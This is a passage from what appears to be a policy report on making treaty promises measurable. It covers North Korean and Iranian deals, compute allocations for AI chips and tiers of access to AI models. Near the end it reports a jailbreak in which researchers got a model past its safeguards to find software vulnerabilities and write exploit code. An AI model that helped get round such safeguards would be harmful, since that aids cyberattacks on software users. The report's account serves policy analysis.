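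KEDO reported that by the end of 2001 it had spent over $745 million in loans and removed 5.8 million cubic metres of rock and soil to level the site. These are poor metrics for a promise of electricity, because a supplier could meet a spending or excavation target without producing any. North Korea received none from the project, which was about 30% finished in November 2003, according to PBS (2003), and 34.5% finished when KEDO ended it in 2006, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*.

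If the Agreed Framework had set intermediate deadlines for signing the construction contract and pouring foundations, North Korea could have shown a default in the 1990s, when KEDO could still have corrected it. The deadlines would have had to pause whenever North Korea withheld labour or access.

### Why the Agreed Framework collapsed

In October 2002 US officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. After its board met on 14 November, KEDO (2002) called this a clear violation of the agreement and suspended oil shipments from December. It said future shipments would depend on "concrete and credible actions" to dismantle the programme. KEDO let one last cargo of 43,500 tonnes go ahead, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US and allies suspend future fuel oil shipments to North Korea* (2002).

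On 12 December 2002 North Korea announced that it would restart its frozen facilities. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003. KEDO suspended the reactor project for a year from December 2003, saying that North Korea had not met the conditions for continuing (KEDO 2003), and ended it in May 2006.

One explanation is that the agreement failed only because North Korea cheated. The oil record partly supports this. KEDO had delivered nearly all the oil it owed, North Korea had tolerated earlier delays, and KEDO's board gave the enrichment programme as its reason for stopping deliveries. If this explanation is right, measuring deliveries better could not have saved the agreement.

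PBS reported that North Korea gave the unfinished reactors as its reason for resuming weapons work, and in December 2005 its state news agency, KCNA (2005), complained that construction was still at the groundwork stage two years after the deadline. The timing weakens this explanation, because North Korea announced the restart four weeks after the oil suspension and before the reactors' target year had begun. But it knew by then that the reactors would be years late, and it may have pursued enrichment as insurance against a promise it no longer believed. It may equally have meant to cheat from the start, and delivery records cannot show which.

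US policy had also changed. A Congressional Research Service briefing (2003) lists terminating the Agreed Framework as a main element of the Bush administration's approach, and the administration may have welcomed a reason to stop paying. The enrichment dispute still best explains when the agreement collapsed, while the reactor delays help explain why neither government had much left to lose by letting it collapse.

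Each side could prove a shortfall in oil more easily than it could prove who was to blame for the missing reactors. Both governments knew within weeks how much oil was missing, and that knowledge helped to raise money in 1998. As late as 2006, they were still giving opposite accounts of who had failed to deliver the reactors.

### Oil for shutdown, 2007

When negotiations resumed, the parties tied smaller deliveries to specific steps. The Six-Party Talks among North Korea, South Korea, the United States, China, Japan and Russia produced an agreement on 13 February 2007, reproduced in Nautilus Institute's *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007). It followed a principle of "action for action". North Korea would shut down and seal Yongbyon and readmit inspectors. The others would provide energy aid equivalent to 50,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, with the first shipment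 to begin within 60 days. After that, they would provide aid up to the equivalent of a million tonnes as North Korea declared all its nuclear programmes and disabled its facilities.

The text set a date for the 50,000 tonnes, but only for the start of the shipment. It set no date for the million tonnes, which was a ceiling that included the initial 50,000, so the total could be much smaller. The text also left the details to a working group and did not assign a share to any government, so North Korea could not have used it to identify which of the five had defaulted.

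Both sides missed the 60-day deadline in April. North Korea would not act until it recovered about $25 million that a bank in Macau had frozen after the US Treasury accused the bank of laundering money. The February agreement specified how much fuel would be delivered but did not mention this money, and the fuel had to wait until the money was transferred in June. South Korea's first cargo arrived in mid-July, and North Korea shut the reactor at about the same time. The rest of the 50,000 tonnes followed within weeks.

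The larger promise went less smoothly. The five governments divided the million tonnes into equal shares, but Japan refused to contribute until North Korea resolved the cases of Japanese citizens it had abducted. In July 2008 North Korea complained that it had done 80% of the disabling work but received 40% of the aid. It slowed its work in response, roughly as a proportionate suspension clause would have allowed.

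Deliveries reached about three-quarters of the promised million tons of fuel before stopping over verification. In December 2008 the parties failed to agree in writing on how inspectors would check North Korea's declaration, and the United States said that fuel would not continue without such an agreement. North Korea launched a long-range rocket in April 2009, left the talks after the UN Security Council condemned the launch, and expelled the inspectors again. It tested a nuclear weapon in May. Nobody disputed the tonnage, but the parties had never settled what North Korea had to prove to receive the last quarter.

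### Sanctions relief as a list of legal acts

In July 2015, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, known as the Iran deal, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for sanctions relief, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it.

One annex listed the regulations, statutes and executive orders whose sanctions the United States and the European Union would stop applying. Another set the order of events, with relief to begin once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had completed its early steps. The IAEA confirmed this on 16 January 2016, and the relief took effect the same day. The United States waived the listed statutory sanctions, revoked several executive orders and took more than 400 people and organisations off its sanctions lists. Anyone could check these acts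 against the annex by reading official gazettes.

In this respect the deal did well on most of the earlier tests for a precise promise. It stated what would happen and when, and governments alone controlled whether it happened. It did badly on the last test because it measured progress by the repeal of legal barriers, while the benefit Iran wanted was trade. The preamble mentioned access to trade, technology, finance and energy but set no volume for any of them.

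Iran's oil exports recovered quickly because buyers were waiting, but banking did not. The United States had kept its general embargo, which predated the nuclear dispute, so payments in dollars could not pass through American banks. It also still threatened to penalize foreign firms that dealt with Iranians who remained on its sanctions lists. Large European banks had paid heavy fines for breaking earlier sanctions and mostly stayed away. In April 2016 Valiollah Seif, the governor of Iran's central bank, complained in Washington that his country had gained almost nothing from the deal.

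The Obama administration replied that it had lifted every sanction it had promised to lift and could not order private banks to do business. Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London that May to assure them that legitimate business was allowed. European governments also encouraged trade, but treated the banks' caution as a commercial decision due partly to Iran's weak controls on money laundering.

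Both complaints were partly justified. Iran received the legal acts on the list but much less of the commerce it had expected to follow. Negotiators could instead have promised an outcome, such as a working payment channel with a stated annual capacity. The governments would then have had to run the channel themselves or guarantee a bank against penalties, which they would probably have resisted.

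### Paragraphs 26 and 36

Two paragraphs of the deal covered what would happen if sanctions relief failed. Under one of them, paragraph 26, the United States would make "best efforts in good faith" to sustain the deal and to prevent interference with Iran's "full benefit" from the lifting of sanctions. It would also not reimpose the listed sanctions or add new nuclear-related ones. Iran stated in the same paragraph that it would treat either act as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

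Reimposing a sanction works well as a trigger because it is a public act with a date. Loss of the "full benefit" is much harder to use as one, since the paragraph doesn't define how to measure that benefit and requires only best efforts. Iran's statement about when it would stop performing its commitments covered reimposed sanctions but not disappointing trade.

Paragraph 36 covered any other failure. A party could take a complaint to a Joint Commission of all the participants, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers could then have another 15 days to consider the dispute, and either side could ask a three-member advisory board for a non-binding opinion during that time. The Commission had up to 5 more days to consider that opinion. If the complaining party was still unsatisfied and considered the problem "significant non-performance", it could stop performing its own commitments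 in whole or in part, notify the Security Council, or do both.

The process takes about 35 days, compared with the 28 months that the Vienna Convention's procedure could require. The drawback of this faster process is that the complaining party decides for itself what is significant, without a numerical threshold. Under the paragraph, Iran could complain about banking in 2016 but had no way to prove that the shortfall was significant.

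### Iran's reductions and the replies

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. By November the United States had restored the sanctions it had lifted. This was the event that paragraph 26 described, and recognising it did not require calculating a shortfall.

Iran kept its commitments for a year while the Europeans tried to preserve the trade, then reduced them in steps about 60 days apart. In May 2019 it said it would no longer observe the limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water. It exceeded the 3.67% enrichment limit in July, dropped limits on centrifuge research in September, and resumed enrichment at its underground Fordow site in November. In January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on the number of its centrifuges. At each stage it cited paragraphs 26 and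 36 and offered to reverse the steps if it received the promised relief. Inspectors stayed in the country throughout.

The Trump administration answered that the deal was too weak to keep, partly because its limits expired and it did not cover missiles, and that Iran would get sanctions relief only under a new one. European governments had not restored their own sanctions, so every legal act they had promised was still in force, yet European companies left Iran to avoid American penalties. The EU forbade its firms to comply with the US sanctions, to little effect. Britain, France and Germany also set up a company called INSTEX to let firms trade with Iran without moving money across borders. It completed its first transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020.

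In January 2020 the three governments rejected Iran's claim that it was entitled to reduce its compliance. They said they had kept their own commitments, including the lifting of sanctions, and started the paragraph 36 process against Iran. On the text, they had a fair point about their own conduct, but Iran also had a fair point, because paragraph 26 referred to stopping performance of its commitments under the deal as a whole and did not confine the response to the United States. A country can't keep an enrichment limit toward France while dropping it toward the United States, and the same would be true of a ceiling on AI training.

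Trump objected to the bargain itself, so a better metric would not have prevented the American withdrawal. Iran's careful suspension did not restore sanctions relief either. It put pressure mainly on the Europeans, who wanted the deal to survive but couldn't replace the American market or protect their banks from the US Treasury.

The powers on the other side had a stronger remedy than Iran, which had no comparable way to make trade resume. Under paragraph 37, a participant could report significant non-performance to the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned in late September, although Russia, China and Iran disputed that the step was valid.

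## Compute allocations

Governments that offer AI chips today mostly offer to remove a legal barrier, as happened for Iran in 2016. Under a *compute allocation*, a government goes further and promises that a stated amount of processing power will be available in the recipient state by a stated date. Drafters have to choose a unit for measuring that power and decide when the chips count as delivered.

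### Units

A count of chips is easy to check, but AI chips differ greatly in speed. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has just under a third of the H100's performance. A provider state that promised 10,000 chips and sent A100s would deliver only about 3,150 H100-equivalents.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, rates chips by *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing another chip's TPP by 15,800 gives its performance in H100-equivalents.

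TPP leaves out memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but reads data from its memory over 40% faster, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a large model. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on chip sales to China only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). A treaty could set minimums for each chip on the same two measures.

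Without such minimums, a provider state could reach a large TPP total with ordinary graphics cards. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade body, raised the reverse problem in its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that would have capped the computing power most countries could import. SIA (2025) objected that the country quotas covered mainstream products regardless of their use. The US government never enforced the rule.

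The table shows the same allocation in six units. It assumes that each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and that the provider state has 10 million H100-equivalents, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Unit | 10,000 H100s running for a year |
|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 |
| TPP | 158 million |
| H100-equivalents | 10,000 |
| Megawatts of power | about 14 |
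| Accelerator-hours (one AI chip available for one hour) | 87.6 million |
| Share of the provider state's stock | 0.1% |

Megawatts are useful for planning a site, but newer chips do more work per watt, and a building can have a power supply and no chips. Accelerator-hours are a better unit for a trigger because the total falls when chips arrive late or break down. A chip that starts work on 1 December adds only one month to that year's total. Counting in H100-equivalent-hours also corrects for differences in chip speed. The parties would still need to state how many chips must be connected to each other, since a thousand separate machines can't train a large model together however many hours they run.

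### Dilution

A fixed compute allocation shrinks relative to what the leading companies use. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, performance grows about 15.6-fold in three years (2.5³), so a fixed allocation would shrink to about one-sixteenth of its original size relative to the leading supercomputers.

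The growth came about equally from more chips and faster chips, each contributing a factor of about 1.6 a year. A promise of 10,000 of the newest chips, replaced every year, would therefore lose value more slowly than a promise of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| Years after signing | Relative size of 10,000 H100-equivalents | Relative size of 10,000 newest chips | H100-equivalents needed to keep pace |
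|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 40% | 63% | 25,000 |
| 2 | 16% | 39% | 62,500 |
| 3 | 6% | 24% | 156,250 |

More recent sales figures show little sign that growth has slowed much. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending 25 October 2026 was 110% higher than a year earlier, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). If newer chips perform more calculations per dollar, the computing power sold grew faster than the revenue. These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the largest clusters, since they cover sales to the whole market.

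A recipient state that wants to run diagnostic software in its hospitals may not care if its allocation shrinks relative to the leaders' compute, because its chips will do the same work in the third year as in the first. The decline matters more to a state that gave up training its own models and expected to stay within reach of the leaders. If the leaders accept a training ceiling, their growth may slow, and a fixed increase of 2.5 times a year could then require far more compute than the bargain intended. Drafters should therefore tie the allocation to measured growth.

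A provider state could promise a share of its compute stock, but the recipient can't see that stock, most of which belongs to private companies. A January 2026 US export rule shows that a provider state can obtain some of the data needed to count it. The rule limits a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to US customers, and requires the seller to report its US shipments when it applies for a licence.

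A treaty could turn that kind of ceiling into a minimum. It should count the total processing performance (TPP) of all AI chips, though, because an obligation set as a share of one chip model's domestic sales would shrink once domestic buyers moved to its successor. An outside auditor would also need to check the chip makers' reports, since the provider state would owe less if the chip makers undercounted.

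### The United Arab Emirates

A government announces a compute allocation, officials license it, a company ships the chips, and engineers install them and connect the power before the recipient's own institutions can use them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has spent over a year and a half moving through these stages with the United States.

During President Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, the country's main AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres there.

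Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the United States approved the export of thousands of advanced chips, on condition that the UAE kept them in a secure environment. On 8 May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first batch had arrived and said the first 200 megawatts of the campus would come online "very soon". If the reported 100,000 chips a year for G42 had been an obligation starting in 2025, the UAE could have shown a US default before any chips arrived.

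The licensing requirement then largely disappeared. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allowed UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies to receive advanced chips without a licence from 10 July 2026. The rule refers to the 2025 framework but does not specify a number of chips. Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply again. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, plans to do so under mostly American ownership, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, and might keep its access that way.

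The UAE has made the more clearly quantified commitment, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade. It also fought alongside the United States against Iran, which the Commerce Department cited as one reason for the July change, Semafor reported. The investment gives the UAE some informal leverage, since it could slow its spending if the chips stopped. But without an agreed number of chips, the two governments would have no common way to decide when a slowdown was justified.

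Computing capacity can also be lost after it is delivered. Entrepreneur Middle East's *Sovereign AI Will Run Faster on Shared Compute* cites a Reuters report from September 2026 that the UAE is likely to replace the single campus with a network of sites, some of them underground. It adds that Amazon's cloud business decided not to restore one of its three UAE data-centre zones after Iranian strikes damaged it. A treaty would need to settle in advance whether the provider state must replace computing power that a third country destroys.

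### The H200 chips that China did not take

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, sales that US controls had prevented. Under the January 2026 rule, sellers had to certify that the exports would not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The United States also charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the country on their way to China.

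Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. In August 2026, James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each buyer was reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries by then.

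In November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, from Tom's Hardware, noted that Hong Kong could not supply the power to run the chips that had to stay there. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 600,000 chips would need about 840 megawatts. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China.

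Beijing probably caused most of the shortfall up to that point. CNA's sources said the Chinese government was withholding approval for large imports, although Chinese companies wanted the chips. An earlier report put the likely total of approvals below 200,000 and said officials wanted firms to use Chinese processors for inference. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise also said China had largely refused delivery, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

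The American offer also had drawbacks, because the tariff raised its cost and the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's latest chips. Nvidia gave no reason for stopping, which makes it harder to assign responsibility for the shortfall after 17 November.

China had not accepted restrictions in return for these chips, but a recipient state could refuse chips in the same way and then claim that the provider had defaulted. To prevent this, the treaty could treat chips as delivered once the provider has offered them for handover at an agreed place and the recipient's authorities have refused them or failed to respond within a set period. The treaty would also have to fix the chip model and price, because otherwise a provider could make an unattractive offer and claim to have met its obligation when the recipient refused.

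### Which stage should count

A trigger should depend on running chips that the recipient state's own institutions can use, measured in H100-equivalent-hours over the year. Licences and shipments are easier to attribute to the provider state, but the chips stored in Hong Kong would have satisfied a shipment target of 600,000 without being used.

The best argument for an earlier stage is that a working data centre depends on both sides. If the recipient state provides the land and electricity, its own delays could cause a shortfall that it then uses as grounds to suspend its duties. The treaty can address this by giving the recipient a deadline too. For chips due to run by 31 December, the recipient might have to certify by 30 June that the building has power and cooling. Each day the recipient is late would give the provider state an extra day. If the provider state's companies build the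 whole facility, they can reasonably bear all the risk of delay, except for delays in permits that only the recipient can issue.

Licences should have their own, earlier deadline. The first batch reached the UAE about six months after the November approval, so a provider state that has issued no licences by the spring is unlikely to have chips running by December. A state that misses the licence deadline could have to explain the delay and present a new schedule, but the missed deadline would not yet allow suspension.

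The trigger should not measure how much the recipient uses the chips, because a provider state shouldn't be in default when a university leaves its machines idle. According to Entrepreneur Middle East, the software company Cast AI found average utilisation of GPUs, the type of chip most AI runs on, was around 5% in the corporate systems it examined. The article's author runs a network that sells shared computing and has an interest in low figures, but companies do buy enough capacity for their busiest days.

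### How a provider state could meet the number and withhold the benefit

A provider state could charge the full market price. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, 10,000 H100s would cost over $300 million. Lokshin, a World Bank economist, estimates in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) that hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of producing compute. Because chips sell at world prices, production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries, and cheap electricity does little to help a poor country.

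Borrowing costs matter more. Lokshin calculates that an operator whose cost of capital is 10 percentage points higher than a large American cloud company's pays about $0.29 more per chip-hour, or about $25 million a year for 10,000 chips running continuously. A provider state could therefore help such an operator substantially by lending it the purchase money at a low interest rate, without discounting the chips.

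A promise to sell "at market price" is also risky when chips are scarce. CNA reported that a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October 2026, roughly three times the price a year earlier. The agreement should set a maximum price or state who pays the difference.

A provider state might also count chips that serve its own companies. Most of the chips in the reported UAE agreement were to go to American firms, and Al Otaiba said American technology on the campus could serve roughly half the world's population. An allocation measured by the number of chips on Emirati soil would include all of this capacity, even if local universities could not use any of it. The count should cover only computing hours that the recipient state can assign, regardless of who owns the building.

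Conditions on users can have a similar effect. The UAE rule covers government agencies but excludes state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees. A laboratory that runs on a ministry's research grant would need its own approval. BIS has 30 days to decide on each application, but the rule does not require it to approve any. A treaty could list the eligible institutions in an annex and count their compute hours toward the allocation only once they can log in.

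Remote shut-off is a risk wherever the provider state's companies operate the system or supply software it can't run without. They could close the recipient's accounts or refuse updates after the delivery date. An inspection on 31 December would miss this, but a count of available hours would show it during the year. A clause could also require the provider state to give notice and a reason before any deliberate shut-off, and count the lost hours as a shortfall unless an agreed exception applies.

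### Export rules that change after delivery

BIS (2026) announced a rule on 15 November 2026, effective four days later, that shows how a provider state can restrict chips it has already allowed a country to buy. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

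The requirement can apply to chips already in operation. If a data centre later starts renting more than this amount of computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs American authorisation (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already had such customers received 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

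The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters file reports, which are due monthly according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). American firms in these countries therefore have easier access to the chips than local ones.

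Suppose Malaysia had accepted a training ceiling in 2025 in exchange for 10,000 H100-equivalents a year. The November rule would not have cancelled that promise, but Malaysian companies would now need licences that BIS could delay or refuse. If the treaty counted only operating hours, Malaysia could show the shortfall, but the United States might reply that it was enforcing its security laws. To prevent that dispute, the treaty could list the export conditions in force at signing and count hours lost to any later condition as undelivered, unless both sides agree to that condition.

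A provider state would find that hard to accept. The US government issued the rule to close a gap in its earlier controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as Chinese companies rented computing time there. A compromise would let the provider state impose new conditions for security reasons but require it to replace the lost hours in another form, such as access to a data centre in a third country.

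### Checking a delivery

Both governments can verify most of an allocation with existing methods. To verify shipments, they need customs records and a list of serial numbers. The January 2026 rule on sales to China requires an independent laboratory to confirm the chips' performance, including the speed of their memory and of the connections between chips. The laboratory can test a representative sample that it chooses. It must have its headquarters in the United States, so a recipient state would probably want a second laboratory or one appointed jointly.

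Sampling also works after installation. If inspectors visit a site with 10,000 chips and test 400 picked at random, their estimate of the share that is working will have a standard deviation of at most 2.5 percentage points. They should also run a standard job across the whole cluster on a date the operator doesn't know in advance, because a cluster with slow cables can fail this test even if its chips pass individually.

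For the rest of the year, the parties can rely on electricity meters and on the software that assigns chips to users. A site meant to run 10,000 H100s that never draws more than 3 megawatts is not running most of them. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, so some recipient governments may soon collect such data for their own reasons. The scheduling software can show how many hours were available to each institution. If the provider state controls that software, the recipient needs its own copy of the logs.

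The provider state's security checks can also provide evidence of delivery. According to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, a US official told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a shared view that would let American policymakers see whether anyone was misusing its clusters. Records detailed enough to reveal an unauthorised user should also reveal a cluster that is switched off. A recipient state that accepts such monitoring should insist on receiving the same data.

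### The diversion objection

The most serious objection to compute allocations is that the chips may end up with someone else or be used in ways the agreement forbids. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that being a good partner on Iran did not show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure.

The risk is greater under an agreement that restricts training. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of its maximum speed would perform 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling Scher and colleagues propose, in about three days. A recipient with enough compute for useful research could therefore break the agreement within a week, unless inspectors noticed.

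The limits Scher and colleagues propose would already put a cluster of this size under inspection, whether the recipient bought the chips or received them as an allocation. Delivering the chips in quarterly batches would also limit losses from diversion, because the provider state could stop after the first batch if chips went missing. The treaty should define the evidence that justifies stopping, such as serial numbers that inspectors can't find or computing time sold to a prohibited customer. A general standard such as "risk of diversion" would let the provider state withhold chips whenever it liked.

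This reply is weaker if the recipient state lawfully suspends its duties. The recipient would then have the chips and, if the training ceiling is one of the duties it may suspend, permission to exceed that ceiling. Barring suspension of the ceiling would remove that permission, but a government determined to break the agreement would still have the hardware. The provider state could avoid this by keeping the chips on its own territory and offering remote use, but it could then switch them off during any dispute.

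A data centre in a third state that both governments trust might be the best compromise for large allocations. The recipient's institutions would hold the accounts, and the host would promise to cut them off only if the inspectors' findings supported it. Smaller allocations could stay in the recipient state. Under the November rule, BIS lets a foreign data centre supply Chinese companies with up to 750 H100s' worth of computing power before this licence requirement applies. The United States would therefore struggle to argue that a few hundred chips in a friendly country's universities are too dangerous to deliver.

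## Access to AI models

A developer can open an account for a foreign customer in minutes, without waiting for a shipment or power supply, and can close it just as fast. A promise of model access therefore has to specify when access will begin and how long it will last. It also has to specify the kind of access, because some kinds are much more valuable to a recipient state than others.

### Access tiers

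An *access tier* is a defined level of permission to use a model. A provider state could promise any of six.

| Tier | What users can do | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use the model through an app or website, within a subscription's limits | The developer |
| API | Connect their own software to the model and pay for what they use | The developer |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on their own examples, while the developer keeps the altered copy | The developer |
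| Vetted use | Use a version with fewer safeguards, once the developer or a government has approved them | The developer or that government |
| Hosted weights | Run a copy of the weights in a data centre in the recipient state or a third state, without taking the copy away | Whoever controls the data centre |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the weights | Nobody |

*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. A developer can train the model to refuse these tasks and add *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and block the risky ones.

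The tiers suit different recipients. A firm building an accounting service needs the API, because a chat subscription won't let its software call the model. A laboratory that designs gene therapies needs vetted use, because safeguards may otherwise block its ordinary work. A government that fears a cut-off would do better with hosted weights, since anyone who wants to stop the model has to act at the data centre. But a hosted copy becomes outdated, and the developer has no duty to replace it unless the treaty sets dates for new versions.

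### What a clause can measure

*Release lag* is the number of days between a model becoming available in the provider state and in the recipient state. Developers announce most releases, and a recipient can confirm when it gained access by logging in. The metric matters less if provider states accept the same training ceiling as other states, because there would be few new models to wait for. Recipients would then care more about keeping access to the models they already use.

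A treaty can limit the *longest interruption*, the longest unbroken period in which eligible users lose a model they had before. Under a 14-day limit alone, a provider could repeatedly cut access for 13 days and restore it for one, leaving users with about 26 days of access a year. A second limit on the total days lost in a year, perhaps 30, would prevent this.

A treaty can also require equal prices and usage limits. To check compliance, the recipient state's embassy in the provider state could open an ordinary account and compare its terms with those offered at home. Where access requires vetting, the parties can count the approved organisations in the recipient state. They can also forbid any rule that excludes people or organisations because of their citizenship or the location of their headquarters. One such rule took effect in the United States in June 2026.

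### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and said they were the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 did not divert cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets vetted organisations search important software for flaws. By early June the programme had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

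On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government letter ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter cited national security without specifying the concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

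Officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could do the same in its tests. Anthropic is an interested party, although it also reports that Commerce Department testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. 9to5Mac, citing the news site Axios, reported that the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release.

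*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and government agencies on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, which removed the licence requirement for listed organisations and their foreign employees. A Kenyan engineer at a listed American firm could therefore use Mythos 5, while a Kenyan firm could not. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Fable 5 remained unavailable for another few days. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was then still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its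 international partners.

Because the company could not tell its users' nationalities, the order hurt American customers as much as foreign ones, and the Americans' complaints probably helped to shorten it. Foreign users can't count on that protection for long. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a government will be able to cut off only foreigners, with much less harm to its own economy.

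### Trusted partners

While the models were off, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met at Évian in France. On 15 June, representatives of several countries talked with American officials, mainly Lutnick, about giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. A government with partner status could claim access for institutions it selects, whereas a scheme for companies might give a bank in Lyon an account without giving the French state any right to access that it could enforce.

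Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the same phrase, "trusted partners", for a list of American organisations. The status has since let companies use the most advanced models before their public release, and in September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported widespread uncertainty about who has it. By July officials were close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing models, but three months later the administration had still not published it. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, questioned whether the framework was really voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists among the unknowns which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A recipient state that had accepted restrictions in return for trusted status could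 not prove a default under unpublished rules.

The European Union had to negotiate for access. Anthropic first showed a Mythos model in April to a group that included no EU organisation, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026). After lobbying from Brussels, the company proposed in late May to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, use the model. The two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of access, and the June order complicated the talks. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds that the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested the original Mythos, did not receive 5.1 either. ECO reported that a British official had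 told the Financial Times that colleagues feared this was a sign of things to come.

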